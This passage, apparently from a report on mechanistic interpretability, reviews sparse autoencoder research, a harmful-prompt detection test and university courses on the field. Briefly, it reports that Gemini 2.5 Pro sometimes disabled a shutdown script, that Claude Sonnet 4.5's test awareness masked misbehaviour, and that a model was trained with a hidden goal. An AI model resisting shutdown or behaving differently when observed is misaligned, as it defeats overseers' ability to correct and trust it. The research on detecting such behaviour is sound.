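The last row has the lowest loss. The autoencoder can produce it with offsets of −4, −5 and −0.2. Adding these to Mx, which is (3, 4, 5), gives (−1, −1, 4.8), and ReLU changes that to (0, 0, 4.8).

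The strength comes out as 4.8, although 5 would rebuild the activation perfectly, because the lower value reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. Side effects like this led researchers to look for better designs. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Gated Sparse Autoencoder, which rebuilds activations more accurately for the same sparsity.

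Even with a better design, neither term of the autoencoder's loss measures whether features are meaningful or what the language model does with the activation. An autoencoder can reach a low loss with features that nobody can interpret or that the model never uses, so researchers have to test for both problems separately.

### The rise of the method in 2023 and 2024

In results published in September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues scored each feature by how well a language model's description of it predicted where it would be active. On average, their features scored well above single neurons, random directions and the directions found by older statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last one. Many individual scores were also low. Scores for the first five features in one layer ranged from −0.11 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect.

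In *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations and examined one with 4,096 features, most of which they found much easier to interpret than the neurons. They also looked for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder was working, but found nothing satisfactory.

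The use of sparse autoencoders spread anyway. Anthropic applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which includes Nanda, listed scaling them to larger models as one of its two main goals. In July 2024, Nanda said one fault of his problem list was that it left them out. Researchers compared designs mostly by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. This made progress easy to measure, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before the features became useful.

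### The test on harmful prompts

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a different kind of test in March 2025. Because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an autoencoder against, they tested whether autoencoders would help with a task that matters to people outside interpretability, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

The test used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. The training set had 4,046 prompts, some of which included jailbreaks, text added to trick a model into complying. Another 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and included jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Some of these prompts only looked harmful. For example, some quoted a dangerous request but only asked the model to repeat it in capitals.

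Smith and colleagues expected a classifier based on a few autoencoder features to do best on the new prompts, because it would be less able to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. They compared it with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the activation. They scored both by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

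The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the new kind of prompt. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training data. About 20 features together could fit it and also worked on unseen prompts of the familiar kind, but they did distinctly worse on the new kind. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations instead of the originals. This lowered the probe's score by 0.0018 on unseen prompts of the familiar kind and by 0.048 on the new kind. The autoencoder had apparently discarded information useful for classifying unfamiliar prompts.

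The autoencoders did help reveal a flaw in the data. An early version of the classifier relied on a feature for question marks, which led Smith and colleagues to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They then removed such clues from the data. The autoencoders therefore contributed to the excellent score of the linear probe that outperformed them. However, the researchers thought they could have found the clues without autoencoders.

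They decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority for now, while keeping the method as a tool. They also suspected that the field had invested too much in it. A single task would not have changed their minds, and harmful intent may be too vague a concept for a few features to capture. But other teams had found similarly poor results when they used autoencoders to make a model forget something or to steer its behaviour. One exception was an Anthropic study of prompts about misusing biology, in which autoencoder features had a slight advantage.

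Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared autoencoders with simple methods on a wide range of classification datasets. The simple methods did about as well, even at finding accidental patterns and faulty data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once the researchers compared them with a strong alternative. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both this study and the one on harmful prompts, so the two are not fully independent.

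Researchers can also create artificial data from features they have chosen, then check whether an autoencoder finds them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reported that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in such a test. This shows that an autoencoder can miss most of the features even when the data consist of them. The 9% figure doesn't carry over to language models, because real activations may have a different structure.

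### Do the same features come back?

If autoencoders discover features that a model really has, training another autoencoder on the same model should produce largely the same features. In a related comparison, Bricken and colleagues found similar features in different models and took this as a sign that features exist in some sense beyond any one model.

Later evidence was less favourable. In 2025 Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. According to Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one. Many features in the larger one were also combinations of features from the smaller one.

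The example of the French legal text suggests why. If the language model handles "legal" and "French" separately, an autoencoder with room for only two features may learn exactly those. An autoencoder with room for a third can lower its penalty by adding "French legal text", because that one feature incurs a penalty of 2.00 and the other two together incur 2.80. Both autoencoders minimise the same loss, but a researcher who looked only at the larger one might conclude that the model has a special mechanism for French legal text.

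Besides varying with size, features can change with the random numbers that training starts from, which Barez and colleagues include among the method's known failures. A feature that appears in only one run may still be useful, for instance as a warning sign, but it is much weaker evidence about how the model's computation is divided than a feature that recurs across runs.

### What autoencoders and their successors can do

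The method has worked best for finding things nobody had thought to search for. Researchers studying why language models make up facts found features that were active on the names of people or places the model had some information about. Strengthening or weakening these features made the model invent answers to questions it would otherwise have declined, or decline simple questions it could have answered. This test doesn't depend on whether the features are the model's true parts.

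In another experiment, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to find it with the help of autoencoders. A linear probe couldn't have replaced the autoencoders at the start of the search, because training a probe requires examples of what to look for.

Newer designs have addressed some known faults, including feature absorption. For example, a feature for words beginning with S may not activate on "snake" because a separate snake feature already covers that word. Smith and colleagues thought that Matryoshka autoencoders, which change the loss only slightly, had made substantial progress on this problem. But they doubted that transcoders or crosscoders, relatives of the autoencoder that researchers use to follow features from layer to layer, would transform the field soon.

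### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It advised others to start with a practical safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. The team thought its 2024 work on autoencoders would have gone much faster if it had measured progress by such tasks.

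The main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. The model's rate of misbehaviour on existing safety tests had dropped to 0%, but it rose to about 8% when the researchers suppressed this awareness with a steering vector. They computed the best vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Autoencoders did no better, despite the work put into them.

In a second example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team investigated by reading the model's written reasoning, without needing to look inside the model. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about whether to finish its tasks or accept the shutdown. When the team told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

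Google DeepMind still called full reverse engineering "one bet among several". Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reported that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead".

Four days later, Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, defended that vision in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares pragmatic work to fixing broken software by changing settings until it runs. The fix may hold for a while, but nobody knows when it will fail. Gao wants to understand why a safety method works, because future AI systems will probably differ a lot from present ones and that understanding is more likely to carry over to them.

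Gao also disputes the claim that progress in ambitious work can't be measured. The circuit for indirect object identification has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, 1,664 in total, and doesn't cover the MLP layers. His team has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also used a slightly stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average over all the training data.

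That comparison favors the newer work because Gao's team trained special models with few connections, which are easier to understand, while the older circuit came from an ordinary model. Gao concedes that this makes the two harder to compare, but expects the technique to extend to existing models. He also admits that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised.

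One reader replied that full understanding was unattainable because no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. The reader saw little reason to call the programme ambitious if Gao only wanted explanations more reliable than those of rival methods. But the reader liked most of the research Gao described, so the two disagree more about the goal than about the next experiments.

David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, objected on different grounds. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares Galileo with Venetian glassmakers, who had an urgent practical use for their lenses in making spectacles. Galileo had no practical reason to point a telescope at the sky, yet what he saw changed astronomy. Bau wants researchers to use language models to study what thinking and meaning are. He revised the text after a reader pointed out that Galileo hoped to learn something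 about whether the Earth moves around the Sun. The corrected story is fairly consistent with Google DeepMind's advice, which leaves room for curiosity if researchers set a time limit and then test what they have found.

A third camp formed within weeks. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* credits the pragmatists with grounding their work in real behaviour but argues that both sides miss something.

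### An audit of causal claims

Both camps rely on causal interventions, but it can be hard to say what these prove. Suppose a researcher replaces one attention head's output and the model's answer changes. To conclude that the head normally produces the answer, she has to assume that the replacement didn't activate another route through the network. Lin and Liu call such conditions identification assumptions. Economists commonly state them, so readers can argue about whether they hold.

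In 2024 Makelov and colleagues showed that researchers can alter a direction in a model's activations, see the effect they expected, and still be wrong to conclude that the behaviour normally depends on that direction.

In May 2026, Lin and Liu published an audit of ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and related methods. One person coded all ten. None had a section that set out its identification assumptions, six discussed some of them, and four did not mention any. In five, the coder found that the researchers had used a measure of success, such as how readable the features were, to support a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true. Only two papers clearly separated measures of success from causal claims, and both were written to expose faults in existing methods.

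Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately rather than at random, and they say the results can't show how common the problem is. They also wrongly describe the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied as GPT-2, so their coding of the papers may contain other errors.

In a larger check, two people independently coded 30 papers using only their titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 contains a section on assumptions, but an abstract can't show whether the paper has one. For 57% of the papers, the coders agreed on how fully the assumptions were disclosed. Their kappa was only 0.26, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 papers that relied on a measure of success in place of stated assumptions, depending on how they settled the coders' disagreements.

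The audit is therefore weak evidence about the field as a whole. But its recommendation doesn't depend on the counts, because readers can't judge a causal claim without knowing its assumptions. Lin and Liu recognise that a standard section could become a formality, but even a perfunctory list of assumptions would give reviewers something to question.

### Reviews that never close

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the case of two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found both partly correct. The first two had used methods too different to compare, and a reader of either would have had no warning that its explanation was only partly correct.

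The choice of what to measure can change which parts of a model look important. Suppose a student is looking for the heads that make a model write "she" instead of "he", and the two words start with scores of 10 and 13. Swapping head A raises both scores by 2, while swapping head B raises only "she", by 1. If the student measures the score of "she", head A looks more important. If the student measures the probability of "she" compared with "he", head A has no effect and head B raises it from about 5% to 12%. Nanda advises measuring the difference between the two scores, which avoids this problem.

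In June 2026, Lan and colleagues proposed a public website where researchers could post replications, failed experiments and criticism of a paper at any time after publication. Experts would turn the lessons into revisable guidelines, and the site would record which claims depend on which evidence. Much of this discussion already happens on forums and chat servers, where it is hard to find and may disappear.

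Under the proposal's first guidelines, researchers should test an explanation on data they didn't choose by hand, report the cases where it fails, and run the method on a random network to see whether it still produces convincing results. The second wave borrowed the random-network check from the first wave's 2018 tests of saliency maps. Barez, who co-wrote the proposal, also led the survey that suggests five common dimensions for judging explanations.

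Lan and colleagues note that ARENA and Nanda's guides teach people to run experiments but not to audit other people's. They hope the guidelines might one day become textbooks for university classes. The plan's weakest point is probably that it depends on researchers checking others' work without getting a publication for it. An organisation called Second Look Research does some of this checking by publishing replications of interpretability and AI safety studies.

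### Which taught methods have kept their place

Both camps still use activation patching as a basic tool, though it now comes with more warnings. Google DeepMind cites self-repair, where other parts of a model make up for one that researchers have disabled, as one reason full reverse engineering still seems far off.

Linear probes and steering vectors, both simple methods, have gained support. Smith and colleagues now expect probes to monitor models for unsafe behaviour using little compute. Their result doesn't resolve the old objection that a probe finds information without showing how the model uses it, but that may not matter to someone who only needs to detect unsafe behaviour reliably.

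Interpreting neurons one at a time has fallen out of favor, although many problems on the 2022 list called for it. Sparse autoencoders were meant to replace it, but they have lost their strongest justification, the hope that they would reveal a model's own set of concepts. They remain useful for exploring a model or a dataset, and what students learn about using them to generate hypotheses has held up fairly well so far.

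Researchers still disagree about how useful it is to study small models. Google DeepMind leaves toy models and GPT-2 Small off its list of good places to start exploring, since what researchers find there may not apply to current systems. Gao thinks that fully understanding a small model would help researchers learn how to understand the next one, and one of his readers wants to start again from a single layer. Most beginners' exercises use models of this size. Whichever side is right, these models take little compute to run and are good for practice, but a student can't assume that a circuit found in one of them also exists in a model that people actually use.

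## University courses on explainability and mechanistic interpretability

University students often first encounter interpretability in a single lecture of a course on another subject. Others take a short course or join a reading group. A dedicated course that lasts most of a term is better evidence that the field has been codified, because the instructor has to decide what belongs to the field and in what order to teach it.

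### The first courses on explainable AI

Interpretability was taught in single sessions before it had full courses. Been Kim gave a tutorial at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2017, and her slides draw largely on the position paper she wrote with Doshi-Velez that year. *Repository Entry for CS 236* (Vredenburgh, 2023) describes a module on interpretability and explanation in a Harvard graduate seminar that otherwise covered subjects such as electronic commerce and prediction markets. The module seems to date from the academic year 2017–18.

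The earliest dedicated course with a surviving schedule is the seminar Explainable Machine Learning, which Köthe and Rother (2018) ran at Heidelberg University from April to July 2018. Twenty-nine students registered, and 26 were listed for a talk and a written report. One student's report, *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (Wimmer, 2018), is dated 9 July, so the seminar did take place. In the same term, Ulm University's *Seminar Visualization techniques for neural networks* (2018) covered a narrower part of the subject.

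Köthe and Rother defined the field broadly. Their students presented LIME and Network Dissection, but also image generators, methods for learning which images are similar, and ways for a network to estimate its own confidence. Nobody presented SHAP or Miller's survey, though both were on offer. The long list of suggested papers omits those by Lipton and by Doshi-Velez and Kim, though both had been out for at least a year.

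LMU Munich ran a seminar on the limitations of interpretable machine learning in summer 2019. The organisers thought it wasteful that seminar papers are usually put away and forgotten, so they had the students write a book together. The book covers methods including LIME, permutation feature importance and accumulated local effects plots, and describes conditions under which they may fail, such as when features are strongly correlated or the model doesn't capture causal relationships.

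MIT's *Structure and Interpretation of Deep Networks* was a short course of seven 90-minute sessions, held between 17 and 30 January 2020 for at most 30 students. Each session centered on a practical exercise. The reading for the first session included the papers by Lipton and by Doshi-Velez and Kim, which by then seem to have become the usual starting points.

Harvard's course is harder to date. The surviving schedule, Harvard University's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is for spring 2023, when Hima Lakkaraju taught the course with two colleagues. There was probably an earlier version. The Chinese website Zhuanzhi reposted a very similar course description, without a visible date, in *机器学习可解释性,Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*. University of Idaho's *Lecture 14 Explainability in Machine Learning* (2020), from autumn 2020, credits slides by Lakkaraju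 called "Interpretability and Explainability". Her teaching material was in circulation by then, although the slides could have come from a talk.

One slide in the Idaho lecture repeats Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability word for word but credits it to Lakkaraju. The lecture gave students no reason to think anyone disputed the definition.

Chen (2021) taught *COS 598*, a course of 28 lectures, at the University of Maine in spring 2021. It has the same title as the course on Zhuanzhi, and parts of the two descriptions match almost word for word, so one was probably modelled on the other. Chen spent ten lectures on readable models, such as short rule lists and models that compare a new case with typical examples. He taught LIME in the fourth lecture, criticism of post-hoc explanation in the twelfth, and the definitions of interpretability only in the thirteenth.

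The University of Mannheim in Germany offered *CS 707*, a seminar on explainable AI for up to ten students, in 2020. For its *Seminar on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the university recommended that every participant read a set of introductory articles, including Adadi and Berrada's 2018 survey and Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper.

### The first courses on mechanistic interpretability

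In 2023, the Harvard course devoted one week to mechanistic interpretability. Students read *Zoom In* and a 2022 essay by Olah, along with a paper on Tracr, a compiler that turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. Because researchers know which program the weights implement, they can check whether an interpretability method recovers it.

In *Introducing Mechanistic Interpretability*, Setpal (2024) explained transformer circuits and sparse autoencoders to the group Machine Learning @ Purdue on two dates in February 2024. The earliest dedicated course that can be dated is a Saarland University (2024) seminar on interpreting language models, which began that April and was worth four or seven credits. Its organisers called mechanistic interpretability a "relatively young and burgeoning" field.

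It may not have been the first. In winter 2025/26, another teacher at Saarland University offered *Software Project* (2025), in which students spent a week on each of six methods and then did their own project. The teacher warned them that it would be about as much work as a bachelor's thesis, "speaking from experience of the last few iterations". Those iterations are undated, and some may have come before April 2024.

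More courses followed quickly. Brown University's *Interpretability of Language Models* (2025) ran in the spring. In the autumn, Sarah Wiegreffe taught *CMSC848R* (2025) at the University of Maryland. She and Saphra had criticised the loose use of "mechanistic" a year earlier, and the course title does not include the word. Geva and Gottesman's *Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025), a 13-week course at Tel Aviv University, began in late October. Carcassi's *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models* (2025), at the University of Amsterdam, was a project course in which students started group work in the second week. *Transformer Architecture LLMs and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) was listed under a biology course number.

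At least four more courses began in early 2026. Northeastern University's *Actionable Interpretability* (2026) covered how to make interpretability methods useful in practice. Another Northeastern course, *Neural Mechanics* (2026), put PhD students from other fields into teams with computer scientists. Each team studied how language models represent a concept from the non-computer scientist's field. *Interpretable and Explainable AI*, a graduate course at Rutgers University, covered readable models, post-hoc explanation and mechanistic interpretability as three separate approaches. Stanford (2026) first offered CS 221M at the end of March.

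Stanford received more than 200 applications, far more than its staff expected. They enlarged the class as much as they could but still had to turn people away for lack of staff, mentors and computing power. Interest in the subject was clearly no longer confined to a few specialists, although Stanford's number can't safely be compared with Heidelberg's 29 students in 2018, because it is for applications and Heidelberg's is for registrations.

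The University of Utah's *CS 7930* is a reading group that students can take for credit. Enrolled students are graded only on participation, and anyone else can take part without enrolling. The date of the course is unknown.

These dates depend on which web pages have survived. Courses are hard to find if their material sits behind a university login or their teachers don't keep a public website in English. Older pages also decay, and MIT's includes an apology for broken links. Researchers with laboratory websites and universities in the United States are probably overrepresented. There may well have been courses earlier than the first ones found.

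### Ten syllabi compared

The ten courses in the table left enough detail to compare. None of them lists a textbook on interpretability as required reading.

| Course | Dates | Format | Main topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köthe and Rother, Heidelberg | April–July 2018 | Student talks and reports | Attribution, visualisation, simpler stand-in models, image generation |
| MIT | January 2020 | Seven sessions with exercises | Attribution, internal representations, altered inputs, fairness |
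| Chen, Maine | January–April 2021 | Lectures, homework and a project | Explaining image networks, readable models |
| Harvard University | Spring 2023 | Weekly topics with four or so papers | Attribution, counterfactuals, fairness, generative models |
| Saarland University, seminar | April–July 2024 | Student presentations | Probing, circuits, autoencoders, patching |
| Geva and Gottesman, Tel Aviv | October 2025–January 2026 | Paper discussions with assigned roles, exercises | Parts of the transformer, features, circuits, factual recall |
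| Northeastern University, *Actionable Interpretability* | January–April 2026 | Paper discussions with assigned roles, project | Mechanistic methods, human studies, editing models |
| Northeastern University, Neural Mechanics | January–April 2026 | Lectures and a team research paper | Steering, representations, causal methods, circuits |
| *Interpretable and Explainable AI*, Rutgers | January–May 2026 | Student-led discussions, project | Readable models, attribution, mechanistic methods |
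| Stanford | March–June 2026 | Notebook lectures, guests, project | Attribution, probing, steering, causal methods |

Stanford's schedule lists papers for only one session. The other nine courses have full reading lists, which fall into three groups: four on explainable AI (Heidelberg, MIT, Maine and Harvard), three on the internals of language models (Saarland, Tel Aviv and Neural Mechanics) and two that cover both subjects (*Actionable Interpretability* and Rutgers). The next table shows how many lists in each group include a given work, counting optional readings.

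| Work | Explainable AI (4 lists) | Mixed (2) | Language models (3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Lipton | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| LIME | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| An experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues on how people use models | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Network Dissection | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Patchscopes | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
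| *Zoom In* | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| The circuit for indirect object identification | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Molnar's overview article | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The reading lists for explainable AI courses and language model courses have very little in common. Lipton's paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper, and the LIME paper are on most of the explainable AI lists and none of the three language model lists. The indirect object identification paper and Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a new prompt so that the model generates a description of what the activation represents, are on most of the language model lists and none of the explainable AI lists. Integrated gradients is the only work in the table that both groups assign, and one of the five courses that list it makes it optional.

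Sawant and Krejčí now treat one of *Zoom In*'s claims as a premise of mechanistic interpretability, yet the article is missing from all three reading lists on language models, probably because it deals with image networks. Saarland's seminar assigned *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* instead. *Zoom In* does appear in courses that introduce the subject to a mixed audience, but no other Circuits article from *Distill* is on any of the nine lists.

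Molnar's book is on none of them, although *Actionable Interpretability* opened with an overview article he co-wrote, paired with Lipton. Kaestner does recommend the book in *Interpretability and Explainability*, as supplementary reading for a single lecture where the required item is either Rudin's paper or a podcast with her. A student who needs to understand SHAP quickly is better served by a chapter of Molnar than by the original paper, but a research seminar is supposed to teach people to read original papers.

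The reading lists are less independent than they look. Of the 19 papers on the Rutgers schedule, 12 had been on Harvard's three years earlier, and Suraj Srinivas, who helped to teach the Harvard course, was scheduled to give a guest lecture at Rutgers on the failures of feature attribution. David Bau taught in the MIT short course, leads the laboratory behind Neural Mechanics and was one of Stanford's invited speakers. Geva and Gottesman credit two earlier seminars for their course's format. A paper that appears on four syllabi may therefore reflect the decisions of only two or three people.

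The courses agree more about methods than about papers. Seven of them focus wholly or largely on the internals of language models: Saarland's seminar and project course, the courses at Tel Aviv, Maryland and Stanford, and the two at Northeastern. All seven have at least one session on probing, although the reviewers who defined mechanistic interpretability disagreed on whether it includes probing. Six also have a session on circuits, and five have one on sparse autoencoders.

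### One reading list a year later

Saarland's seminar ran again in 2025 with the same instructor, so its two schedules can be compared as the editions of Molnar's book were earlier, though on a smaller scale. Of the 18 main readings in 2024, the 2025 schedule kept nine, made six optional and dropped three (Saarland University, 2025). One of the dropped readings was Patchscopes, which the other courses on language models had only begun to assign.

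The nine readings that stayed include *A Mathematical Framework*, the logit lens, indirect object identification, *Towards Monosemanticity* and a paper on control tasks, which use random labels to check whether a probe has found anything. The six demoted readings include the paper on applying autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet. The biggest addition was three weeks of case studies, on topics such as how a model decides to refuse a request. These changes suggest that the field has a fairly steady set of tools and fast-changing examples of their use, though half of the main list is a lot to replace in a year, and the list reflects the choices of only one seminar.

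A third edition, Saarland University's *Interpreting and Analyzing Neural Language Models* (2026), went online with a notice that its text came from the previous year and would be updated. The text still described the field as young and burgeoning.

### Stanford's course from week to week

CS 221M had four instructors, three from Stanford and one, Atticus Geiger, from the interpretability company Goodfire. The plan was five weeks of lectures with interactive notebooks, in which students run and change code during the lecture, then four weeks of mostly guest lectures and a final week with project presentations.

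In the first five weeks, students start by studying models from outside, observing behaviour and scoring inputs. They then train probes on activations, and from the third week they intervene. Six of the eight sessions on methods are about interventions: an introduction to causal methods, steering, the theory of causal abstraction, causal mediation analysis, the design of counterfactuals, and ways to automate the search.

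Causal abstraction defines precisely what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, guesses which part of the network holds each intermediate result, and checks whether changing that part has the effect it would have in the algorithm. Suppose a model adds three numbers, and the researcher guesses that it first adds two of them and stores the subtotal in one part of a middle layer. Given 1, 2 and 3, the model outputs 6. The researcher runs it on three other numbers, then repeats the first run with only that part copied from the second. If the guess is right, the output should be the second run's subtotal plus the remaining number from the first run.

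If the second run is on 4, 5 and 6, its subtotal is 9. The first run keeps its third number, 3, so the algorithm predicts that the answer will change from 6 to 12. The score is the share of swaps, over many pairs, after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

The session on designing counterfactuals matters because a badly chosen second run cannot support a conclusion. The table shows the expected answer after the swap under each of three hypotheses.

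| Second run | The part holds the subtotal | The part holds only the first number | The model doesn't use the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| 4, 2, 6 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 2, 1, 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Only the first row distinguishes all three. With 4, 2 and 6, a researcher who sees the answer 9 might think she has found the subtotal when she has found the first number. With 2, 1 and 6, both runs have the same subtotal, so she can't tell a subtotal from a part that does nothing.

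The readings for the last of these sessions include distributed alignment search, which is for cases where the subtotal doesn't sit in a convenient group of neurons. It looks for a direction instead. If h is the activation in the first run, s the activation in the second and v a direction of length 1, the swap is

h′ = h + (v · s − v · h) v

If h = (3, 4), s = (10, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h has a component of 5 along v and s has a component of 6. The swap raises h's component to 6, which changes h to (3.6, 4.8). Training adjusts v until the swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts.

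A search this flexible can find a direction that the model doesn't normally rely on, the problem that Makelov and colleagues had described. *Actionable Interpretability* assigned their paper in a session called "Complications". Stanford's schedule has no session with a similar title, but the emphasis on choosing counterfactuals well partly addresses the same problem.

Seven guest lectures were planned, with speakers including Nanda, Bau and Saphra. By then, Nanda had argued publicly for a pragmatic programme, Bau for curiosity, and Saphra against careless use of the word "mechanistic". Students who missed a guest lecture had to write a 200-word response to one of the speaker's papers.

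Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus* assigns 25% of the grade to attendance and participation and 75% to a project. Students work in groups of two or three, with a PhD student or industry researcher as a mentor. They choose a published paper, reproduce one key figure from it and write a walk-through of the motivation, method and analysis. Staff grade the project on whether the group reproduced the figure and whether another student could follow the explanation.

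This is a sensible task for ten weeks. Many papers come with code, so students would learn little from rerunning a whole study. Explaining one figure makes gaps in their understanding obvious. But the grade doesn't depend on whether the figure supports the conclusion the paper draws from it. A group could choose a figure from a paper that later work has overturned and still get full marks.

### Teaching from papers instead of a book

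The lack of a textbook in these courses is weak evidence that the field is too unsettled for one. Advanced seminars in most sciences teach from papers because their purpose is to train researchers, and explainable AI courses did the same even after a textbook existed. Chen told students in 2021 that there was no required textbook because the class would mostly read papers and not follow any single source, although Molnar's book had been finished for two years. Harvard's 2023 reading list also consisted of papers. At Columbia University, Hewitt requires no textbook for *COMS 6975*, a PhD seminar on language models, and supplies his own lecture notes on the fundamentals.

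Instructors have used a survey paper, notebooks and exercises to cover material that would normally be in a textbook. Neural Mechanics, a course at Northeastern University, required the 2024 primer by Ferrando and colleagues in its first teaching week to establish a "shared vocabulary for the course", which suggests that students didn't already have one. Stanford's instructors wrote notebooks, and Geva and Gottesman published exercises with solutions for the first five weeks of their course.

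These notebooks are arguably an early form of the textbook. They put methods in a fixed order, with worked examples and exercises, and other teachers can copy them. But they lack the corrections that a book gets from outside readers over several editions. Stanford planned to repeat its course in 2027, which would show how much of the first set of notebooks its staff want to keep.

In guest lectures, students hear about results before any book could include them, and can ask the researcher what went wrong along the way. But researchers invited to discuss their own work have little reason to spend the lecture on the strongest arguments against it, so whether students hear those arguments depends on who else is invited.

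The project assignments also suggest that teachers think students can do publishable research in this field. Neural Mechanics asked its teams to write a paper good enough for a leading machine-learning conference, with a lecture on Tuesdays and a progress report on Thursdays. Some students in Saarland's project course had already published their work. Beginners can hardly expect to do that in a highly codified science, where they need years of coursework to reach the open questions. Zuckerman and Merton predicted the opposite, that codification would help newcomers contribute early, though Cole found little support for this. The simplest explanation for students publishing so early is that mechanistic interpretability has many unexplored questions about models that anyone can download.

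### Whether the courses of 2026 took in the criticism

The response was most visible in *Actionable Interpretability*. Students read about extracting features with sparse autoencoders on the same day as a paper reporting that these autoencoders can also interpret randomly initialised transformers, which have learned nothing. The session on circuits covered two papers, one testing the circuit hypothesis statistically and the other examining whether circuits stay the same across training and model size. The first session on written reasoning included *Chain of Thought is not Explainability*. Later in the term, students read the 2018 randomisation tests for saliency maps and Rudin's case for interpretable models.

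Under the grading rules, one student summarises the reading for each session, a second points out its strengths and a third its weaknesses. The third student must find something wrong with the paper even if she likes it, which is practice in the kind of auditing that Lan and colleagues found missing from beginners' material.

Students at Rutgers had a week on the pitfalls of post-hoc explanation and another that included the limits of mechanistic methods. According to the course description, they would consider what SHAP and LIME "actually guarantee" and learn to judge methods as well as understand them. Neural Mechanics included control tasks in its session on probes and a paper on faithfulness in its session on circuits. In a single lecture, *Interpretability*, Minneker (2026) wanted students to distinguish the evidence of a probe from that of an intervention, and to assess honestly what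 interpretability "can and cannot deliver today".

Neither Northeastern's Neural Mechanics nor Stanford's course has a session named after sparse autoencoders, though Stanford's course description includes them. Maryland had given them two sessions in autumn 2025. The lack of dedicated sessions may be a reaction to the disappointing results of 2025, but Bau's laboratory and Geiger had always been more interested in causal methods, so their courses might have looked the same anyway.

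Courses included criticism from early on, so teachers were not simply catching up in 2026. LMU Munich devoted its entire 2019 seminar to failures of the methods. An MIT course in January 2020 covered why some methods give no reasonable explanation, and its teachers included Adebayo, who had led the 2018 tests of saliency maps. Chen assigned those tests as reading in 2021, along with Rudin's work. In 2023, a Harvard course spent a week on pitfalls, and the University of Utah's *Local Explanations for Deep Learning Models* taught five types of method and then reviewed how researchers evaluate them. From its first edition, Saarland's seminar recommended that term papers include quantitative validation "so that you show it's not an illusion".

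The 2026 reading lists mostly left out the newest negative results. None includes the Google DeepMind test on harmful prompts or Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison of autoencoders with simple methods, both about a year old when the courses began. Geva and Gottesman listed an optional paper that defends using autoencoders for steering if researchers select the right features. Northeastern did assign *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which was also only a year old.

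A student who took one of these courses in 2026 was thus more likely to learn a method alongside an objection to it than someone reading an introductory chapter on SHAP in 2019. The syllabi don't show whether this makes students better at judging explanations. Northeastern has started to look into this by inviting students in Neural Mechanics to take part in a study of what they learned.
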